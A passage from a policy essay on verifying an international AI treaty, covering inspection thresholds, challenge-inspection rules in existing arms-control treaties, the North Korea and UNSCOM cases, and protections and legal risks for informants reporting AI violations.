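If *L* is nine times *C*, the threshold is again 10%. The table applies this threshold to the warehouse example, where the probability was 21% after the technician's account alone, 61% after a hot thermal image and 3% after a cold one.

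| Probability of a violation | Expected cost of inspecting | Expected cost of staying away | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.97*C* | 0.27*C* | Stay away |
| 21% | 0.79*C* | 1.89*C* | Inspect |
| 61% | 0.39*C* | 5.49*C* | Inspect |

Nobody can measure *C* and *L* precisely, and they change with circumstances. A needless visit does more harm late in the year if the treaty caps the number of inspections and only two are left. If *C* tripled, *L* would be only three times *C* and the threshold would rise from 10% to 25%, so the 21% allegation would no longer justify a visit. The cap can also make the threshold irrelevant. A verifier with 60 allegations above 10% and only 20 permitted visits has to rank them by probability and seriousness.

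### Why a cheap check comes first

The formula compares inspecting now with never inspecting, but staff can also check further before they decide. Suppose they have 100 allegations like the technician's, each with a 21% chance of being true. If they inspect every site, they make 79 needless visits, which cost 79*C*.

Staff do much better if they order thermal images first and visit only the buildings that look hot. At the rates in the warehouse example, about 19 of the 21 real violations would look hot, as would about 12 of the 79 innocent buildings. Staff would make 12 needless visits and miss two violations, at a total cost of 12*C* + 18*C*, or 30*C*. This is about 49*C* less than the cost of visiting all 100 buildings, so each image is worth buying for up to about half the cost of a needless inspection. The number of visits also falls from 100 to 31.

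A further check is worth making only if its result could change the decision. At 61%, another independent check as strong as the thermal image could lower the probability only to about 16%, which is still above the threshold, so staff should send inspectors without waiting for it. At 3%, a strong positive result from a different source, such as delivery records, would raise the probability to about 16% and justify a visit. Staff should therefore keep the technician's report open after a cold image, as long as the remaining checks require few resources.

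Delay also has risks. If a satellite image would take three weeks and the operator is already loading lorries, staff may do better to inspect at a probability of 21% than to wait.

### Inspection votes in two existing treaties

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand an inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The council can stop it only if three-quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

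Getting inside takes longer. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can then dispute the site's boundary, and has up to 108 hours from the team's arrival to provide access. A violator could therefore have five days between the notice and the team gaining access. In the meantime, inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site, but not people on foot or their private cars. This gap may be tolerable for chemical weapons production, but a person could carry an AI chip out in a rucksack.

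No state has publicly requested a challenge inspection under the convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the 2018 attack on Douma, instead of bombing Syrian sites. States may worry that an inspection will find nothing, or that the accused state will demand one in return. If so, making inspections easy to request has not been enough to overcome their reluctance.

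The Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite default, because an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 council members vote for it within 96 hours of the request. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. While the council deliberates, the director-general asks the accused state for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. An approved team must arrive within six days of the request. The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody has tested these rules in a real dispute.

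The two defaults would often lead to different results. If 20 members of a 51-member council wanted an inspection and 31 did not, the inspection would fail by ten votes under the test-ban rule but go ahead under the chemical weapons rule, because stopping it would take 39 votes.

A state that wants to plant a report and an honest informant whose government has many allies would both prefer the chemical weapons rule. The better default for AI depends on how often planted and honest reports arrive, which nobody knows yet. The threshold formula favours letting inspections proceed if a missed violation does much more harm than a needless visit.

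### North Korea in 1992 and 1993

The IAEA took most of the milder steps in North Korea before it demanded an inspection. Hans Blix, then its director general, described the sequence to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993).

In May 1992 North Korea declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation. The agency's samples of plutonium and nuclear waste did not match each other. They suggested several operations and some undeclared plutonium, though the analysis could not establish whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

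The agency then followed up information from the United States about sites that might hold the missing waste. In September two officials accepted an invitation to visit one of the buildings. Their hosts told them that it had one storey, and they saw only military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction later revealed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, that looked designed for nuclear waste. Other pictures showed workers covering a second suspected waste site with earth and planting trees and shrubs on it. The invitation was still useful, because the same officials visited a different site that month and became convinced that it had nothing to do with nuclear work.

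In late November Blix asked for another informal visit, this time to take samples. He thought a visit would be less dramatic than a special inspection, the IAEA's procedure for seeing places beyond its routine visits. The agency had never used that procedure at an undeclared site. North Korea did not agree. After more talks, the agency formally requested a special inspection of the two sites on 9 February 1993.

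North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. According to a United Nations record, it offered to keep discussing the discrepancies. The IAEA's board, made up of member states, looked at the pictures in a closed session and called for urgent access without a vote. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement under which it had accepted inspections. On 1 April the board found it in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the Security Council. That month the IAEA again offered to protect any military secrets at the sites, but it did not gain access.

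In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded its reactor in a way that prevented the IAEA from working out how much plutonium the country had made. According to a later IAEA summary, the agency has never been able to verify North Korea's original declaration.

In a statement on the IAEA's website, North Korea said that the United States had masterminded the agency's demands. The United States had supplied the satellite pictures and had good reason to embarrass North Korea. But the agency's own samples had already shown that some waste was missing, so its case did not depend on trusting the Americans. An AI verifier that receives satellite pictures from a rival of the accused country should look for the same kind of support in data it collected itself.

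A refusal is also evidence. Suppose 80% of guilty states would refuse access, but only 20% of innocent ones would, mostly to protect military secrets. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a refusal would raise the probability that the technician's allegation is true from 21% to about 51%. That justifies more pressure but doesn't establish a violation. The IAEA avoided this problem by treating North Korea's lack of cooperation as a breach in itself, and an AI treaty could do the same.

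### The draft AI treaty's rules

The version of Article X on If Anyone Builds It requires "credible information" and approval by a majority of the executive council for an inspection. The host must then open the site within 24 hours. Until it does, officials may watch the site and inspect any person or vehicle leaving it, which covers chips carried out in rucksacks and private cars. The limit is 20 inspections per party per year, and the council can change it by majority vote.

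| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | IAEA in North Korea | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start an inspection | Any party | Any party | The director general | Any party, or the council itself |
| Basis | All appropriate information | Monitoring data or technical intelligence | Samples and satellite pictures | "Credible information" |
| Vote | Three-quarters of all members can stop it | 30 of 51 members must approve it | Board supported it without a vote | Majority must approve it |
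| Time limit | Access within 108 hours of the team's arrival | Arrival within six days of the request | Urgent access, never given | Access within 24 hours |
| Use | No public request | Treaty not in force | Refused | Only a proposal |

Unlike under the two existing treaties, under the draft the council can act on its own staff's analysis, so an informant would not need to persuade a government to sponsor the allegation.

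The majority rule could cause trouble, however, because Scher and colleagues would begin with only the United States and China on the council. Both would have to agree to form a majority, so each could block inspections of its own sites and any increase in the limit of 20. Excluding the accused state from the vote, as the chemical weapons rules do, would leave its rival to decide alone. The council would need several more members before either rule could work.

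The draft also requires both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspectors. This makes it harder for an accuser to put a spy on the team, but the accused could delay a visit by rejecting names, so both sides need to approve a long list in advance. The chemical weapons rules bar nationals of either state from the team, but they let the accuser send an observer if the host agrees. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings.

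### Evidence standards

The test-ban treaty's rule on evidence would stop almost any planted insider report. An inspection request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical intelligence such as satellite pictures, or both, so an informant's word is not enough. This makes sense for nuclear explosions, which shake the ground, but a research team with a small cluster of chips may leave no trace that a satellite can see. Under the same rule, an honest engineer on that team could never trigger an inspection by reporting it.

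A better standard for AI would require some evidence that does not depend on the accuser, and a written estimate of the probability that the allegation is true. It should not require documents, because an engineer who hears that the verifier ignores reports without files may stay silent, or may copy the files and get caught.

The inspection request can expose informants too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the request must include the information behind the suspicion, and the director-general sends it to the accused state. If it mentions two visits by someone who services chillers, the company will be able to identify him within minutes. A verifier could send the accused state a short request based on the thermal image and the delivery records, and show the informant's account only to a few cleared council advisers. The accused state would have less chance to rebut the allegation,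 so the advisers should include people from states friendly to it.

### Managed access

Managed access rules let inspectors check a site while the host protects unrelated secrets. Under the chemical weapons rules, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit what laboratories may test samples for. It must also make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is not part of a violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from a doorway.

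Managed access discourages planted reports by making inspections less useful for spying. In the earlier example of a state that wanted to see a rival's hall, the expected gain from planting a report was 30 and the expected loss was 25. If managed access halved the value of what the state saw, the expected gain would fall to 15, and planting the report would no longer be worthwhile.

An AI verifier couldn't simply copy the chemical weapons rules, because logging off the computers in a data centre could remove the evidence inspectors came to see. Letting inspectors choose machines at random would work better. Suppose the warehouse's owner covers 2,500 machines and claims they all mine bitcoin, and inspectors pick 30 for the owner to uncover. If one machine in ten is an AI server, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 100 is, the chance is 26%, although those 25 servers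 would hold 200 chips, far above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites.

This method can show whether a site contains chips, as in the warehouse case, but not what the chips are doing. To find out whether Hall 4 at the declared data centre is training a forbidden model, inspectors would also need to see job records or rerun a sample of the work.

Managed access also changes the threshold, because it can keep inspectors from finding a real violation, and the formula assumes they always find one. If they find it with probability *d*, the verifier should inspect when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *dL*). If covers and locked rooms cut *d* to 50% and *L* is still nine times *C*, the threshold rises from 10% to 18%. But if they also halve *C*, because a needless visit exposes fewer secrets, the threshold goes back to 10%. Hosts should therefore get the protections that reduce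 the harm of a needless visit by a larger proportion than they reduce the chance of finding a violation.

Too much protection for the inspected site would discourage honest informants. Someone who expects inspectors to see only covered racks has little reason to risk losing a job or going to prison, especially since an inspection that finds nothing would make the next report about the same site harder to believe.

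### Penalties for abusive requests

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council reviews every challenge inspection afterwards and considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one. If it finds abuse, it examines whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. The test-ban treaty has stronger penalties. If its council rejects or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it can suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council, according to a copy of the treaty held by the Federation of American Scientists. Article X of the draft AI treaty has no penalty for abusive requests.

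Penalties should increase the loss from being caught planting a report. In the example of the rival's hall, raising that loss from 200 to 300 would make planting unprofitable if the chance of exposure stayed at 10%.

A council might wrongly treat a visit that finds nothing as evidence of abuse. If the verifier inspects sites where the chance of a violation is 21%, 79 of every 100 visits will find nothing even if nobody lied. Governments that faced a penalty after each of these visits would stop passing on uncertain reports, including true ones. The council should punish an accusing government only on evidence that the government knew its claim was false, such as an altered document traced to its own intelligence service.

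Penalties also apply only to states that openly request an inspection. A state can avoid them by sending a trained engineer to the reporting office with planted evidence and letting the council act on the analysis of the council's staff. The treaty would need to ban planting evidence through any route. It should not extend the penalties to individual informants who are wrong, because a frightened employee can't be sure that an inspector will agree with her.

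### Rewards and published findings

Paying a reward only after independent confirmation protects well against fabricators who want money, but not against an intelligence service, which can pay its own agents. It also leaves honest informants with the risk that inspectors won't confirm a true report. An engineer who would lose $300,000 in pay by reporting, and who thinks there is a one in four chance that inspectors will confirm her report, would need a reward of $1.2 million to break even.

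Some true reports will never earn a reward because inspectors can't confirm them. If an informant had told the IAEA about North Korea's hidden storey in 1992, inspectors would still not have confirmed the report. The verifier could pay for legal help, relocation and a modest income while a case is open, and reserve the large reward for confirmed reports. Fabricators would try to claim this support, so staff should first confirm an informant's identity and job, then review the payments every few months.

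Publishing negative findings helps a falsely accused operator and reduces what a rival can gain from a smear. Under both the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties, the inspection report goes to all member states and must describe how much access the inspectors had. That description is essential because inspectors may not see everything. If the IAEA had announced after its September 1992 visit that the North Korean building held only military equipment, it would have been wrong about the building, even though that was all the officials saw.

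Other people may read "inspectors found nothing" as "the informant lied", and someone with a true story about another site may then decide not to come forward. A published finding should give the date of the visit, the rooms that inspectors entered and what they looked for, without describing the original report. If the visit took place two weeks after the alleged run ended, the finding should say so. Before publishing, staff should warn the technician and ask whether anything in the text could have come only from him.

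## The reporting channel as a route for espionage

Managed access limits what inspectors learn inside a site, but an informant may already know the site's secrets and can pass them on. A reporting channel creates three risks. A state could use it to collect a rival's model weights, code or plans. The accused state could monitor the channel, or send its own people into it, to find out who is talking. An outsider could also break into the verifier's files and steal the secrets and the informants' names.

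The reporting channel could give a spy inside a laboratory legal cover, though it would add little as a way to send files home, since a spy already has other ways to do that. The version of Article X on If Anyone Builds It would require parties to protect people who give credible information about violations to the verifier "or a Party". Read literally, this wording would give an engineer at an American laboratory who sent such information straight to a Chinese ministry the same protection from prosecution as one who went to the verifier. The article has no rule for a report that also includes the model's design.

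### How American agencies used UN inspectors in Iraq

The best-known case of a state spying through a verifier involves the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM kept cameras at Iraqi factories and research sites, and its inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations.

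According to Gellman (1999) of the Washington Post, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations and picked up ordinary military messages sent by microwave between Iraqi commanders and their troops. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in an army corps's troop rotations. American agencies also ran a separate operation, code-named Shake the Tree, which listened to the radio traffic that Iraq used to hide weapons from inspectors. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation, and the US government confirmed it.

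The Americans hid the antennas because they did not want their access to Iraqi communications to depend on a multinational body. They did not tell UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, or his successor, Richard Butler, about the antennas. Gellman's sources said that the CIA did tell Charles Duelfer, the American deputy to both men, so that headquarters staff would not interfere.

Officials told Gellman that they had knowingly accepted the risk of discrediting international inspections because the stakes were high and discovery seemed unlikely. But UNSCOM technicians detected unexplained bursts of radio signals when American spy planes flew over, and an Iranian agent in Baghdad told Tehran about encrypted transmissions. Britain intercepted the agent's message and asked the US National Security Agency for an explanation in May 1997.

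Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials, and the US government never confirmed the story. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* Ekeus doubted that the antennas existed, because Iraqi agents were constantly taking the stations apart and should have found them. But American officials who had flatly denied placing agents on UN teams in January declined to repeat the denial in March.

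Even the confirmed facts were damaging. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors and called it a byproduct of the mission. One official said that Americans on the teams worked only for UNSCOM, but Washington debriefed them afterwards. An AI verifier that borrows engineers from governments should expect those governments to debrief them too. An engineer who spends six months reading reports about a rival's laboratories can pass on what she remembers without using a hidden antenna.

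Iraq spied on the inspectors too. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* describes Iraqi agents bugging hotel rooms and offices, tapping telephones and placing spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad operations, partly to get advance notice of inspections. Heritage is a conservative American think tank that favoured a hard line on Iraq, but the account is plausible because any state facing surprise inspections has an obvious reason to spy on the inspectors. An informant who spoke to an inspector in a bugged room would have had no protection from being overheard.

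In March 1999, a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The panel was largely internal, since 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999) lists Duelfer among them.

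A verifier that hired its own staff would reduce the problem but not remove it. A permanent employee may still have family at home whom a government can threaten. In AI, the people best able to judge a report about a training run have mostly worked for the companies the verifier checks.

### A break-in attempt in The Hague and a charge from Tehran

In April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, tried to break into the wireless network of the OPCW, the chemical weapons verifier. They had entered the Netherlands on diplomatic passports and parked a hire car at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, with an antenna and other hacking equipment in the boot. Dutch intelligence officers stopped them on 13 April and put them on a plane to Moscow. The Dutch defence ministry described the operation that October, and the US Justice Department published charges against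 the four and three others the same day. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the visit a routine trip.

The Dutch displayed the equipment, so the official account is much better supported than Lavrov's. The OPCW was then working on two cases in which Russia had a strong interest, the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, and the attack in Douma. The Dutch also reported that the team had planned to go on to the Swiss laboratory at Spiez, which analyses samples for the OPCW. An AI verifier would also have outside partners, such as translators, lawyers and satellite-image companies, and some might be easier to break into than its headquarters.

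Hackers have also obtained names from a verifier. In November 2012 the IAEA confirmed that someone had taken contact details from a server it had already stopped using and posted them online. The details belonged to experts who worked with the agency. A list of former informants would be far more dangerous, and would stay dangerous for as long as any of them lived within reach of the accused government.

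Iran has accused the IAEA itself of passing on names. In June 2025, shortly before Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing scientists, Iranian state media published what they described as captured Israeli documents. They claimed the documents showed that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom were later assassinated. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, responded to the broader charge that the agency had helped bring about the attack. He stood by its latest report on Iran and denied that it had provided cover for military action.

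Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the charge about the names is true. Iran has not given a neutral examiner the original files, and it had an interest in discrediting the agency, whose board was about to find Iran in breach of its obligations. Even a list of scientists in Israeli hands would be weak evidence of a leak. The Security Council had named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the most prominent of the assassinated scientists, in a 2007 sanctions resolution, so Israel did not need the IAEA to learn his name.

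The accusation still had consequences. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in early July, and the agency's inspectors left the country. A false accusation of leaking can therefore hurt a verifier that cannot show who had access to a name. The verifier should log every time someone opens the identity file and let auditors from several states, including ones friendly to the accused, inspect the log without seeing the names.

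It could also split the key to that file, for example among three officials from different countries, with any two needed to open it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, discusses cryptographic methods of this kind for licensing AI hardware, so that no single party can issue a licence alone. A thief would have to steal two shares of the key to read the file. But if two of the officials were unavailable when an informant had to flee, nobody could open the file to learn who needed rescuing.

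### How employers and states find informants

An employer may be able to work out who talked to the verifier without breaking into it. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, describes how OpenAI reportedly traced leaks to the press. Its security team built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to the company's Slack messages, email and documents. Staff fed it news articles, and it compared the text with internal messages to identify who had seen the leaked information. The account comes from one anonymous source who spoke to The Information in February 2026, so the details are uncertain, but none of the steps it describes is technically difficult.

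Older methods also work. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once caught a leaker by sending staff what looked like the same email, with one or two spaces between sentences in a pattern unique to each recipient. In 2017 the FBI identified Reality Winner, a US intelligence contractor, after a news outlet showed the government a copy of a secret report to verify it. Creases in the pages suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out. Six people had printed the report, and only Winner had emailed the outlet from her work computer. A verifier that shows an operator a copy of a suspect document for comment could expose its informant in the same way. The verifier should instead describe the contents in its own words or, as with the purchase orders for Hall 4, ask for a whole quarter's documents.

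Each question the verifier asks can also narrow the search for the informant. Suppose 200 people work at a laboratory and the verifier asks about a series of facts, each known to a different half of the staff. After one question, 100 people could be the source. After four, 12 or 13 could, and after seven, only one or two. Software that reads everyone's messages makes this elimination quick. The verifier can slow it down by asking about matters that nobody has reported, and by routinely collecting so much information that it seldom needs to ask a question only an informant could have prompted.

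An accused state can test suspects more directly. It might tell five engineers five different dates for moving the chips and wait to see when the inspectors arrive. It could also send a loyal employee into the channel with a minor but true complaint, to learn what staff look like, which questions they ask and how fast they react. Staff may spot such a dangle by testing the person's access and contacts, but a dangle who reports something true and then goes quiet would be hard to tell from a nervous engineer. It is safest to assume that the accused state knows how the reporting office works. Staff should therefore never mention one informant's information to another, and should delay acting on a single odd detail until a second source could explain the office's interest in it.

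Fear can deter staff from reporting even if the state detects no one. Harack and colleagues point out that a state could lead its staff to believe that it would discover who had talked, or that it would punish everyone who might have. A published breach, or a rumour of one, would make that threat more believable.

Anonymous reporting has continued despite this. AIWI tracked 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of which related to AI safety. Most of the reports went to journalists, and the number of insiders behind each ranged from one to more than 30. The cases include only people who got their stories out, so they don't measure how many others companies caught or frightened off.

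### Limits on what an informant may hand over

Baker and colleagues propose four safeguards that would let employees report violations without turning the channel into a way of stealing secrets.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The parties agree in advance what a protected report may contain | Someone claiming legal protection for handing over a design | Anything a determined spy sends by another route |
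| No models, data or code leave protected systems | Bulk theft through the reporting office | Ideas that fit in a sentence |
| Staff ask only agreed questions | Inspectors fishing for trade secrets | Secrets that the employee volunteers, and rehearsed answers |
| All relevant employees make routine visits of equal length | An employer spotting the informant from the visit | Identification from what the verifier does next |

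The agreed limits would let an insider describe the violation in general terms and give the verifier enough information to investigate further. The chiller technician could say which building holds the racks, when he saw them and who told him about the training run. He would not be allowed to hand over the cooling supplier's confidential designs, which the verifier would not need.

The ban on moving models, data and code protects some secrets much better than others. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte, far too much for anyone to memorize. But an engineer can explain a new training method in a few minutes, and that method might be worth more to a rival. Agreed questions help, since a question about where a hall gets its power is unlikely to draw out a training method. If the laboratory also knows the list, it can ask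 its employees afterwards whether the verifier's staff went beyond it, but a guilty laboratory can also use the list to prepare answers. A verifier could publish the subjects of its questions and the secrets it will never ask about, while keeping the exact wording to itself.

An informant sometimes has to read confidential records to tell whether they are false. Baker and colleagues suggest putting a computer in a room that both sides guard. The laboratory loads its declarations onto it, such as training code and a list of how it divided its computing power, and the employee reads the parts that concern her own work. A representative of each side is present, but neither can see her screen or keyboard. This assures the laboratory that the verifier has not read its code, and the verifier that the laboratory has not seen what the employee looked at. The verifier also takes a hash of the declarations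 to check that the laboratory declared the same thing elsewhere.

This arrangement needs the laboratory's cooperation, so it would work at declared sites but not at a secret warehouse. It also conflicts with forensic practice. To authenticate a leaked file, staff should copy the whole storage device, which may hold code that the agreement bars them from taking. They could instead make the copy inside the protected room and have an agreed program run the tests and release only the results. If the operator already submits daily hashes of its logs, an informant could compute the hash of her own copy and bring only that. A match would show that she had held the genuine log, but somebody would still have to examine its contents inside a protected system to learn whether it revealed a violation.

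Routine visits hide the informant only if every visit looks the same. An engineer who stays for 90 minutes when her colleagues stay for 30 stands out, so Baker and colleagues want visits of equal length. They acknowledge that sending everyone would be impractical at the largest suppliers, such as the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, which have around 100,000 employees each. The verifier could see mainly the most relevant staff, while people who aren't closely watched could report through anonymous internet tools such as Tor. A state might still hold back staff who know about a violation or send impostors in their place, although the impostors could then report the deception.

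Harack and colleagues describe a more extreme limit on disclosure. Each person who enters a neutral office could send a single bit, a yes or no on whether they know of a violation, and the system would add up the answers before either side saw them. The answers of 500 employees would together hold about as much information as 60 characters of text, so the channel could leak almost nothing.

The total would also be hard to interpret. If 1% of employees pressed the wrong button or misunderstood the rules, a compliant laboratory would produce five false alarms on average, and one with three genuine informants would produce about eight. Roughly 13% of compliant laboratories would produce eight or more by chance. A hostile service that controlled three employees could produce the same total, and nobody could question them. One-bit reports could help the verifier decide which laboratory to look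 at next, but they could not justify an inspection without other evidence.

### Whether an international body should receive secrets

These safeguards assume that an international verifier should receive insiders' information, and specialists disagree about that. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It would have one body collect both insiders' reports and whatever national intelligence services choose to share. The body would have to protect commercial and state secrets, and inspectors could pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. Disclosing an informant's identity without authorisation would be a violation, but staff could disclose it when they judged this "strictly necessary".

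Baker and colleagues would also let a verifier hear from employees, but would leave spying to national services. Governments have spent decades building those services, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them rather than through its own work. Giving an international agency authority to spy would also expose its members to new risks, whereas states already spy on each other. States with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. A third country might trust the United States to check China, and China to check the United States, since each has a strong reason to catch the other.

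That reliance worked badly over Iraq, where American agencies were confident and wrong. Former UN chief inspector Blix argued in *International inspections are now more vital than ever* that international inspection there had proved more reliable than national intelligence, because inspectors reported to the whole Security Council and were not swayed by national thinking. The Iraq Inquiry records that he had also told the Council before the war that inspectors in a closed society needed help from defectors and intelligence agencies, but had to analyse what they received critically. Blix was defending his own institution, but the Iraq Survey Group's findings support him.

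Harack and colleagues are much more pessimistic than Baker and colleagues about insider reporting on military or secret government projects, though they take no position on whether an international institution should run verification. One reason is that an informant who defects could reveal every important secret he knows, and a state that foresees this would never agree to a strong reporting programme. They think reporting could still work in open fields such as academic research in open societies. Miles Brundage is an author of both papers, and Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, is an author of the more pessimistic one, so the disagreement is not between separate camps.

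Leaving informants to national services would also create a problem for the informants. Harack and colleagues note that a state may keep what it learns from intelligence to itself, because revealing a violation can also reveal how the state found out. A service that recruits the Hall 4 technician might prefer to leave her in place for years to collect whatever she sees, even though she wanted someone to stop the training run. An international office that investigated violations and ran no agents would have much less reason to use her that way.

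A related dispute concerns what information the verifier should give back to governments. According to the Acronym Institute, after the UNSCOM reports the UN panel wanted the relationship with intelligence providers to be "one-way only". The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, later called it shortsighted to cut off the flow from inspectors to governments. A government that never hears whether its tips were right cannot tell which of its sources are lying, and it may stop sending tips. The research group wanted controlled exchange about particular sites, people and purchases, which it distinguished from missions that serve only a government's own intelligence needs.

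The institute is right that feedback improves the evidence. If Defense HUMINT had regularly heard that Curveball's claims were failing checks, his reporting would have been harder to defend. But a rival can also learn something about the accused state from each answer. A government could send 30 invented tips about one laboratory and use the replies to work out what happens there. The verifier could limit its answer to "confirmed", "contradicted" or "not resolved", give it only for specific allegations of a violation, and wait until the case is closed. It should keep a record of each government's false tips, since many about the same site would suggest that the government is using the channel to spy.

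### American and Chinese law on reporting abroad

Existing laws would put many informants at risk of prosecution even if the channel leaked nothing. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to 15 years in prison for someone who takes a trade secret intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government. An engineer who sent a confidential training log to a verifier with Chinese officials on its council might be breaking this law. Prosecutors would have to prove that intent or knowledge, and no court has considered such a case.

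In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers immunity from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to an international body. California's 2025 law on advanced AI also protects some laboratory employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. These protections therefore favour reporting to the government, even though an informant would trust that channel least if the government itself were behind the violation. Someone who reported classified work could also be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, which makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

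Chinese law is broader. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally supplies state secrets or "intelligence" to an organisation or person outside the country. The sentence is normally five to ten years in prison, with life in serious cases and death possible in the gravest. The Supreme People's Court has interpreted intelligence to include unpublished matters that concern national security and interests, so a document can qualify without a secrecy stamp. Since 2021 a separate offence has covered supplying commercial secrets abroad. Neither Article 111 nor the commercial secrets offence requires the recipient to be a foreign government, so an international verifier could easily count as a recipient. The revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 also extends to documents and data related to national security and interests. China pays citizens to report spies, so a colleague who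 noticed the informant's visits could be paid for reporting them. Under rules from 2022, the most valuable tips can earn 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) or more.

The draft treaty's ban on punishing informants would require each state to amend these laws, but neither government is likely to give up its power to prosecute people who send secrets abroad. A narrower exemption might have a better chance. The parties could agree on a short list of facts that anyone may report to one named office, such as the location and number of chips, the dates of a training run and who ordered it. Handing over model weights or code, or going to a rival government, would remain a crime. Baker and colleagues' disclosure limits would also determine who is safe from prosecution, and a laboratory would have less to fear from the list than from a general right to report.

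A judge in the accused state would still decide whether a report fell within the exemption, and a government that wanted to punish an informant could claim that he had said more than the list allowed. The verifier could keep a sealed record of exactly what he reported so that his lawyer could rebut the claim, but producing it in court would confirm that he was the source. Asylum would probably be the only real protection for informants in a state willing to lie about them.

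Until states change their laws, the reporting office should tell people about the legal danger before it asks them anything. The Signals Network, an organisation that supports whistleblowers, advises insiders to get legal advice as early as possible, whether or not they give their names. An American informant can take her evidence to a lawyer under the 2016 exception, although the exception does not clearly cover the lawyer passing that evidence to a body abroad. A Chinese informant has no equivalent, since a local lawyer who helped send the report could face the same charge.
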